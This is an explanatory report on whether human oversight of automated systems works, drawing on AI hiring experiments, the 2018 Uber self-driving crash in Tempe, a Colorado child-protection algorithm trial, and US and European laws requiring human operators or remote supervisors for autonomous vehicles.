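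Applicants may have chosen the AI for convenience rather than because they preferred machines. It could interview them as soon as they accepted the invitation, and they were often applying to several firms at once. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, lists convenience, perceived fairness and a more standardised interview as possible reasons. Applicants' opinions about AI had surprisingly little to do with their choice. In a survey, 77 per cent of those who expected AI to affect them well at work chose the AI interviewer, as did 65 per cent of those who expected it to affect them badly. Only 14 per cent of the people invited to the survey completed it, so these figures are rough, but they still illustrate how people can use a technology while disliking where it is heading.

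#### What happened to them

The AI interviews led to more hiring. These figures count everyone assigned to each interviewer, including those who dropped out.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

In about 5 per cent of the AI interviews the applicant refused to continue with a machine, and another 7 per cent had technical failures. AI-interviewed applicants who got an offer accepted it about as often as those interviewed by a human, and the two groups were equally willing to recommend the firm to a friend. Applicants found the AI less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent for human recruiters). Recruiters, who made the hiring decisions, took about twice as long to review an AI interview,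 according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm after the study ended. The firm supplied the data but, according to the paper's disclosure, had no role in the analysis.

Everyone in the experiment had already applied for an entry-level job paying roughly $280 to $435 a month, and most were in their twenties. People who avoid employers that use AI may never have entered the sample, so the 78 per cent can't be compared with the 66 per cent of American adults who told Pew they wouldn't want to apply to such an employer. The choice group did have a very fair alternative, though, because they could have a human interview for the same job, and a human made the decision either way.

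#### When the AI interview is compulsory

When the alternative was to give up the application, however, most invited applicants did not complete an AI interview. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, ran two experiments on a recruitment platform that required one for junior technical jobs. In the first, 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants completed it. The second drew 34,493 applications, and again about 25 per cent of those invited completed the interview. Human recruiters still drew up the shortlists, and a human manager held the final interviews.

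Three quarters of applicants dropped out, but not necessarily because they refused to talk to a machine. This interview included a coding task and took 30 to 40 minutes, compared with 10 to 20 minutes in the Philippines, and no group faced a human interview of the same length. Many of the dropouts may not have wanted the job very much. Five months later, 16 per cent of them reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21 per cent of those who took the interview and failed it.

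Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avery and others that comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. About 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs faced a recorded interview evaluated by AI, a live online interview or no interview. Requiring the AI-evaluated interview reduced the share who continued by about 53 per cent, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. Good candidates have other offers, and a firm that tracked only completed interviews would miss these withdrawals.

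#### Can a choice of interviewer hurt applicants?

When job applicants can choose between a human and an AI, employers can learn something about their ability from the choice. In the Philippines, those who picked the AI scored slightly lower on the later tests, averaging 47.5 out of 100 on the analytical part, compared with 49.8 for those who picked a human. An employer who noticed this could hold the choice against them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Reshidi, built on the same experiment, in which firms that use the choice as information hire more accurately but leave weaker applicants worse off than random assignment would. If firms ignore the choice, workers gain and firms lose.

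A human role later in the process avoids this problem, because applicants don't have to declare a preference. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants reacted better to the organisation when a human manager reviewed applications that an AI had rejected. Pew's interview did nothing for these rejected applicants. Their better reactions don't show whether they would apply again.

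### Does experience change people's minds?

Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but a field experiment that began in February 2023 randomly assigned people's experience of automation, in paid work rather than transport. The researchers invited 2,375 American workers on the task marketplace MTurk, and 1,502 stayed until the final survey. The workers had signed up for ordinary paid tasks and could have done other jobs on the site instead.

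After an initial survey, each worker learned that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had assigned them to one of two jobs. One paid $3 and supposedly required someone good at seeing the bigger picture, while the other paid $1. Everyone actually did the same work, rating a set of expert comments. Several days later, an apparently unconnected employer asked them whether algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should get food stamps and who should be released on parole.

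Being assigned a job by an algorithm made no detectable difference to the workers' answers, whether they got the good job or the bad one. But those assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the task. An employer could therefore fill every vacancy by algorithm and see no drop in applications, but get worse work.

The comments the workers read did change their views. Some workers rated comments about AI, and others rated comments about fashion. Compared with those who read about fashion, workers who read mostly favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Mostly unfavourable comments reduced support by 8 points. Neither kind had much effect on support for using AI in parole decisions, the use people opposed most to begin with.

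The experience was one small job lasting about eight minutes, and the questions afterwards were about government, not employers. Someone who takes a robotaxi to work every day for a year could well come to trust robotaxis and still want a human to decide who gets parole.

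## Whether human overseers catch errors

People who want a human added to an automated system generally assume that the human will improve the result. That is true only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a program gets 5 decisions in 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches 2 of those 5, but wrongly overturns 3 of the 95 correct decisions, leaves 6 wrong decisions instead of 5. More generally, if the machine errs at rate e, and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct decisions, the final error rate is:

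e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

If a machine is wrong 5 times in 100, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors improves overall accuracy only if they wrongly change fewer than about 2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the machine is wrong once in 100, the limit falls to 0.4 per cent. A more accurate machine is therefore harder to improve on, and in the Zurich prediction experiment people's adjustments made a statistical model's predictions slightly less accurate. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a standby driver who prevents one death is probably worth having even if they also brake needlessly a hundred times.

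### What a takeover requires

In an emergency, a standby driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide whether to brake or steer, and then do it. Meanwhile, a car going 44 mph travels about 65 feet every second.

Noticing an error is the hardest part of oversight to guarantee. If the car sounds an alarm, the driver knows when to look up. But when the software misinterprets the road, it may not sound an alarm because it has not detected a problem. The driver then has to be watching already, possibly after weeks of watching without needing to intervene.

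People are bad at catching the errors of automated systems they supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews studies that found "automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, in air traffic control, aircraft crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so supervisors tend to be less attentive when a machine is more reliable. Drivers also have less reason to pay attention, because on nearly every trip they would arrive just as safely if they looked away.

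### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take control in an emergency. In an earlier Pew survey, 87 per cent of Americans had said they wanted the law to require nearly the same arrangement.

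The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's experimental system was driving. The timeline below includes what those features would have done, according to a simulation by Volvo.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects an object, about 350 feet away |
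| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, with the pedestrian in plain view 243 feet ahead |
| 2.5 | Volvo's warning would have sounded |
| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic brakes would have engaged |
| 1.2 | Uber's system determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Uber's system never identified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A person watching the road would not have had these problems, and a standby driver should be able to help with this kind of failure.

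#### How much time there was

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding. It subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop under full braking from the time left before impact, measured either from the end of the curve or from when the system first detected the pedestrian.

This is a cautious estimate, because a braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered at a steady speed. With the deceleration that police measured at the site (0.92 g), the car would have stopped in about 70 feet:

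stopping distance = v² / 2a = (64.5 ft/s)² / (2 × 29.6 ft/s²) ≈ 70 ft

At a steady 44 mph, the car covered 70 feet in 1.1 seconds. Full braking could therefore have begun as late as 1.1 seconds before impact, so the operator had roughly one second more than the official estimate. A driver who hesitated or braked gently would have lost that second. The operator looked up at about the moment when even instant, full braking became too late.

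About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the operator took manual control 3 seconds after a prompt. In the crash itself, the operator started to steer about a second after looking up. These are rough, single measurements from one person, but they illustrate why a driver can use a window of 2 to 4 seconds if already watching the road, but hardly at all otherwise.

#### Was she simply a bad driver?

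The operator's phone streamed a television show for the entire trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator probably would have avoided hitting the pedestrian or made the crash less severe.

The Uber operator had completed a three-week training course, had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award a few months before the crash. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and blames Uber for doing too little about it. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB had also found inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two earlier crashes, in Florida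 and California, involving cars with Level 2 assistance.

A single crash shows that a company can put a trained person in the driver's seat, satisfy any rule that requires only that someone sit there, and still have nobody watching the road. One crash is not enough to estimate how often standby drivers fail.

#### The brakes that Uber switched off

In Volvo's simulation, automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, usually because slowing the car gave her time to get past. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to under 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, a British research centre re-enacted the crash with a dummy and found that a standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

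Uber disabled these features because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Its own system then delayed hard braking for one second, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. After that second, it still didn't brake fully, because Uber had designed it not to if the crash was already unavoidable. Uber was relying on the human when a machine would have reacted faster. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking system active and phased out the delay.

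### What crash rates can and cannot settle

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers tests whether the machine drives better than a person, but not whether a standby driver would make it safer. To learn that, a company would have to run the same software on the same roads with and without someone in the driver's seat. Even if driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers do, a standby driver might prevent some of the remaining crashes, though perhaps none if they weren't paying attention.

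Raw crash counts are even less informative. The NTSB reported that Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In one of the other four, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. That was probably the right decision, but it was still recorded as a crash. The counts also leave out crashes that operators prevented.

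People care most about deaths, but fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether driverless vehicles are safer. Suppose that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same rate would have a 72 per cent chance of driving 33 million miles (about what Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026) without a fatal crash. It would have to drive about 300 million miles before that chance fell to 5 per cent. Less serious crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers used similar roads at similar times and if minor crashes were equally likely to be reported for both groups, and human drivers often don't report damage as minor as a scraped bumper.

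### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

A remote human may watch a machine, advise it or drive it, and each of these makes different demands.

A remote operator, like a person in the driver's seat, has to notice a problem without being told, often after hours in which nothing has happened. The remote operator also sees only what the cameras show. An operator watching ten machines can give each one at most a tenth of their attention.

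Advising is easier on the human, because the operator can rest or do other work until the machine asks for help. It also allows one person to serve many machines. Waymo's remote staff answered an average of about 73 requests an hour from its Californian cars in the third quarter of 2026. If each request took one minute, slightly more than one person would be busy on average, and at five minutes each, about six. Watching every car continuously would require at least one person per car on the road. Demand could rise well above the average if a power cut put out a city's traffic lights and many cars asked for help at once. The count of requests also doesn't show how long the cars waited or whether the advice was right.

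The drawback of using a human as an adviser is that the machine must detect when it needs help. Uber's system in Tempe did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote adviser would have received a request for help too late to answer it.

A remote driver must go through every step of a takeover and also wait for the video to arrive and the command to travel back. At 44 mph, a car travels 32 feet during a total delay of half a second. In Tempe, that delay would have reduced the operator's 2 to 4 seconds to between 1.5 and 3.5. If the connection fails, no human can intervene, so the machine must be able to reach a safe state by itself. A robot folding laundry can do this by stopping, but stopping isn't safe for a car in the fast lane or a robot helping someone out of the bath.

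The research on complacency comes from vehicles, aircraft, ships and control rooms, so it applies to care robots only by analogy. It provides no direct evidence of how often a remote operator would notice a fall or a wrong pill. The conditions in Pew's scenario look unfavourable, since the operator would be watching a camera at all times for events that might happen twice a year. But an older person who has fallen usually needs help within minutes, not seconds, so a delay that could be fatal on a road might hardly matter in care, where the bigger worry is that the operator wasn't looking.

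### Reviewing job candidates with a biased program

Recruiters have more time than drivers, and nobody expects them to react in seconds. They can still fail to correct a biased program.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested this with 528 people recruited online from across the United States. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates had work histories that an earlier panel had rated about equally good. Two of these four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. The fifth was clearly unqualified. All five were men, and names and student societies signalled their race.

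Participants had no AI recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations that Wilson and colleagues had generated with a chosen level of racial bias. The "moderate" level copied the preferences of three real language models. Since participants had to pick three people, a valid shortlist always had a majority from one racial group.

| Share of AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Shortlists with a White majority, high-status jobs | Shortlists with a White majority, low-status jobs |
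|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| None | 9% | 14% |
| About a quarter | 25% | 23% |
| Half | 49% | 54% |
| About three quarters | 75% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 85% |

Participants' shortlists followed the AI's recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted noticeably only when it recommended nobody from one group, and even then they followed it in 85 to 91 per cent of cases. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still influenced by them. For high-status jobs, their chance of choosing a White majority was about 45 percentage points lower when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when there was no AI. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

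These results are weaker evidence against human oversight than they appear. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants who used the AI to break a tie did not choose a worse candidate. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have accepted such a recommendation. Participants also earned the same whatever they chose, and most had little or no experience of hiring.

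More generally, nobody can see bias in a single shortlist. Choosing two White candidates and one Black candidate from four equally qualified people is reasonable. It becomes suspicious only when it happens in 90 per cent of shortlists, but each participant saw each level of bias just once. A recruiter who reviews applications one vacancy at a time is in much the same position.

#### Professionals who knew about the bias

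In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a mental arithmetic test (for the hiring task) or decided how much of a loan to repay (for the lending task). The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well on the test or repaid generously.

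One group chose without AI help. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

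People can evidently be influenced by an AI's bias even when they ignore its advice often enough to lose money. Without AI advice, the professionals slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the existing bias over nationality.

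Gaudeul and colleagues regard this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, which influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. The 13 interviewed afterward saw their role as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines, so a company that installs a biased program can't assume its staff will object.

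#### Is it really deference to machines?

Three Dutch experiments appear to contradict the idea that people defer to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no automation bias in any of the three samples, which comprised 605 citizens, another 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants.

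The Dutch study tested for automation bias, which it defined as trusting an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. This is a narrower question than whether people catch errors. Someone who accepts bad advice equally from both would show no bias on this measure but would still be a useless overseer. The results suggest that any deference isn't peculiar to machines, so replacing the machine with a second human adviser might not help either.

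In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whatever its source, but the civil servants did not. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, though the experiment had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal. If they are right, vigilance can improve after a well-publicised failure, but it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

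### Social workers who made good use of an algorithm

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection in Colorado. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report on a trial they ran in one large county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams can visit about 30 per cent of these families.

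For a random half of families, the team could consult an algorithm that scored each child from 1 to 20. The score estimated how likely the authorities were to move the child to foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with them. For the other families, the screen showed no score. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where they could see one.

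Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although chance could produce a difference of that size about 7 times in 100. They also did slightly better, by 0.05 standard deviations, on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, a difference that was just statistically significant. The teams achieved this without investigating more families.

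#### They did not follow the score

The workers were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. They improved their choices in other ways, and the share of visited children on whom investigators found injuries rose by 5 percentage points. Teams with the score wrote more in their notes about custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history and left them freer to consider the new allegation. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those with long discussions or notes expressing uncertainty.

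The algorithm in this trial assisted a human decision, whereas the one in Pew's hiring scenario made the first cut. The trial therefore doesn't directly measure how often people catch an algorithm's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from children who received the highest score, 20, but whom the team decided not to investigate. These children later had far more harm than average (0.6 standard deviations) when the team couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 standard deviations more when it could. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it suggests that workers who overrode the score mostly had good reasons.

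#### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

Legal constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide for some of the families, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened. They took the families whose teams had no score, ranked the children by risk and supposed that the authorities had investigated the top 30 per cent. If the workers had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have passed over, they assumed in the algorithm's favour that the child would have been no worse off without a visit. If the algorithm would have investigated a child whom the workers passed over, they estimated the child's harm as:

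max(y − R, H)

Here y is the harm that occurred, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation and H is the lowest possible level of harm. For realistic values of R, workers using the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results on fairness are similarly promising and uncertain. Teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children, while teams with it investigated low-risk Black children about as often as other low-risk children. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the estimate of the change is very imprecise. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50 to 80 per cent when workers had the score, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported them as significant because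 of a software error, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided workers did. For all four groups, workers who had the score came closer to equal treatment than the algorithm alone did, though some of those differences were too imprecise to be sure of.

### What separates the successes from the failures

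These studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but some explanations fit them better than others.

**Information** is the explanation with the most support. The social workers had read the new allegation, which the algorithm never received. The county had also trained them with examples of when to disregard the score. A first report with a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation however low the score is, and a high score doesn't justify one if the allegation isn't legally abuse or neglect. Like the participants in Zurich, the European professionals had the same facts about each applicant as the AI, so they had little basis for improving on it.

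Having better information is not enough if nobody looks at it. The Uber operator could have seen plainly what the car's software had misread.

Time matters too, but having more of it doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. The operator had a few seconds, while the social workers had several minutes per family and colleagues to argue with. The American participants had about a minute per qualified résumé, which Wilson and colleagues chose to match real screening, and the AI's bias still influenced them. Another ten minutes might not have helped much, because the four candidates were equally qualified.

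**Authority** to override the machine doesn't explain why some overseers caught errors and others didn't, because they all had it. The operator could brake, and the reviewers and social workers could reject the machine's advice. Overseers could hardly succeed without this authority, but most of these overseers failed even with it. Rules that give people the right to override a machine satisfy the easiest of these conditions.

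Giving overseers feedback on their decisions is sensible but largely untested here. The European professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Yet the social workers did about as well early in the trial as later, so their success doesn't seem to have come from learning during it. Feedback may matter more for errors that individual cases can't reveal. For example, a recruiter can't know that nine in ten of their shortlists lean the same way unless somebody counts.

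## Laws that require a human

Lawmakers in California and Minneapolis have passed versions of the standby-driver rule that 87 per cent of Americans favoured in 2017, but a governor or mayor vetoed each one. Regulators have instead required a human during testing, on a video link, or in a van sent to move a stranded car. No comparable campaign has sought human monitors for care robots. Most hiring laws put conditions on automated decisions without requiring a person to make them.

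| Measure | Where it required a person aboard | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | Autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Vetoed 22 September 2023 |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | Much the same vehicles | Vetoed 27 September 2024 |
| California AB 33 (2025) | Autonomous delivery vehicles | Passed the Assembly, stalled in the Senate |
| California vehicle rules (2026) | The first stage of testing | Adopted 28 April 2026 |
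| Minneapolis ordinance (2026) | Robotaxis | Vetoed 2 October 2026, override failed 15 October |

### Heavy trucks in California

California has allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2018, but its rules at first excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). AB 316 would have required a trained human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle above that weight. It passed the state Senate 36 to 2 and the Assembly 69 to 4, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*.

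In a statement quoted in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316*, the bill's author, Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, cited driverless cars that had stopped in the middle of the road or driven through emergency scenes. She warned that larger vehicles could kill more people and displace more workers. According to Fortune (2023), the head of the California Labor Federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state. The president of the American Trucking Associations had told Congress that autonomous trucks would not displace drivers. Both leaders had an interest in the outcome, and the number of jobs lost would depend heavily on how fast companies replaced their trucks.

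Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had the power to regulate these trucks. In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) also promised a study of the effects on employment. He vetoed a nearly identical bill a year later, writing in *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He did not dispute in either message that a person aboard would make a truck safer. The disagreement was largely about whether the legislature or the regulator should decide, and how much California stood to lose by waiting.

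The third bill, AB 33, concerned deliveries. An early version, described in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025), would have fined companies up to $25,000 each time a vehicle without a human operator delivered goods to a home or business. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7, according to the California State Assembly (2025). LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025) shows it went to the Senate's inactive file in September 2025, and it was still there in June 2026, about two months before the session's deadline for passing bills.

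#### The polls behind the bills

The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, published a poll in August 2023 to support AB 316. The polling firm FM3 had asked 1,007 likely California voters whether they would support a bill requiring "a trained, human safety operator" in any self-driving vehicle over 10,000 pounds on public roads. *California Voter Attitudes Toward AB 316* (Metz and Del Puppo, 2023) reports that 73 per cent would, 48 per cent strongly, and about 20 per cent would not. The memo does not state who paid for the poll.

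The question did not mention what the operator would cost, and the word "trained" invites people to imagine a competent one. Support changed little when FM3 read out arguments, rising to 74 per cent after favourable ones and ending at 69 per cent after criticism. The union overstated the result by claiming at least 70 per cent support in every demographic group and across party lines (Teamsters, 2023), when support among Republicans was 64 per cent.

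More useful than the headline number is a comparison that Pew never made. FM3 asked how comfortable people were sharing the road with driverless vehicles, then about the same vehicles with a trained operator aboard:

| | No operator | Trained operator aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 25% | 69% |
| Uncomfortable | 72% | 29% |

This 44-point gain on a single measure suggests that a standby driver reassures people on the road as well as winning their support for a rule. Asking the same people both questions probably exaggerated the difference, because it made the operator's purpose obvious. The poll also measured only comfort with sharing the road with the vehicles, not with riding in them.

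Teamsters Joint Council 7's *Teamsters endorse autonomous vehicle bill AB 33* cites another poll, by Tulchin Research, in which 79 per cent of California voters supported requiring a trained operator in self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles.

In 2026, a poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which lobbies for stricter vehicle standards, found that 85 per cent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless trucks, and 81 per cent with driverless cars. But 61 per cent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites these figures in its background to the new rules. If the figures are taken at face value, requiring safety tests for driverless trucks might reassure the public as much as requiring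 a human on board.

#### A driver for the first half-million miles

Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test a heavy autonomous vehicle for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 500,000 without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. Only 100,000 miles of each stage need to be in California. The rules still exclude hazardous materials, bulk liquids and oversized loads, and mostly keep heavy vehicles off streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less.

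The law still requires a standby driver, but only temporarily. The DMV can also penalize a company by ordering it to put a driver back in its vehicles under certain conditions.

A million miles is enough to expose common faults but far too little to establish a fatality rate. The DMV also requires a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

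### Robotaxis in Minneapolis

In October 2026, the Minneapolis council voted 7–6 to require a "human monitor" in every robotaxi, the closest an American city has come to Pew's rule. The monitor would have had to hold a driving licence and sit in the driver's seat, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would have earned at least the minimum wage. The requirement would have started in October 2027. No other US city had such a rule, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*.

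Supporters of the ordinance emphasized jobs at least as much as safety. The council called it Workers Drive Minneapolis, and Robin Wonsley, who helped write it, said it would protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers in the city, according to Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*. The rule makes sense as employment policy, since every robotaxi on duty would need a worker. It is less clear whether today's drivers would get those jobs, and the ordinance guaranteed only the minimum wage.

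Waymo's record complicated the safety argument for requiring a human monitor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's vehicles were in fewer crashes than those driven by people, Mass Transit reported. That is a good reason to allow the cars. Monitors might still prevent some of the remaining crashes, but only if they stay alert, which standby drivers find hard.

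Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. He argued that a monitor "cancels out the benefits" for riders who prefer a driverless vehicle, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*. Disabled residents had testified that rideshare drivers cancelled their trips because of a wheelchair or a service animal, and others feared assault by drivers. Frey called the rule a back-door ban, and Waymo had called it "a de facto ban". CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that the override vote was 7–5, with nine votes needed to pass.

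The access argument is strong for blind people and others who cannot drive, for whom a car that never refuses them could mean independence. Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026) reports that the disability coordinator for Cambridge, Massachusetts, told her city council much the same. The argument is weaker against requiring monitors, because an employee assigned to a car has less freedom to refuse passengers than a driver choosing trips on an app. A monitor might also help someone fold a wheelchair. The fear of being alone with a stranger is harder to answer, since the rule would put a stranger back in the car.

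A robotaxi with a paid monitor needs as many workers as a taxi, plus expensive equipment. Waymo had an obvious interest in calling the rule a ban, but the description is probably fair for any company whose business depends on saving the driver's wages.

St Paul's council ordered a study of driverless vehicles before writing any rules. Its president did not rule out monitors, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

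### From the driver's seat to the control room

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas under the "technical supervision" of a remote human, who must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously. When the vehicle cannot continue within its rules, it stops safely and sends the supervisor a request. The supervisor is therefore "on the loop" most of the time and "in the loop" for unusual manoeuvres.

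Under section 1 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a driver to watch the road is therefore not self-driving in British law. The Act allows for some vehicles with a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over on request, and others without one, for which a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems. The government announced that it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

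California distinguishes remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the vehicle advice or a new goal while the software keeps driving. Both must hold a valid driving licence, but the DMV accepts foreign ones, so companies can place the work abroad. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but those of lighter vehicles have no such limit.

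During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars needed help at once, and the company's vehicles stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers rang the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

The service workers' union SEIU wanted a firmer guarantee and sponsored SB 1246, which at first required one remote worker for every five robotaxis. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. The rule would have required 600 assistants with the whole fleet on the road.

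The committee traced the figure of five to research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to seven each. They could cope with nine briefly, but with only three they began to interfere, mistaking normal driving for a fault. Those supervisors watched their vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants mostly answer requests, so we can infer little from the study about the right number for Waymo. A ratio based on average demand could also have failed in the power cut.

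Unions, firefighters and highway patrol officers supported the bill. The industry's trade association and the United Spinal Association, a disability group, opposed it. The trade association wanted to see first whether the 30-second rule worked. The committee recommended dropping the ratio, arguing that it would lock in a number suited to today's vehicles.

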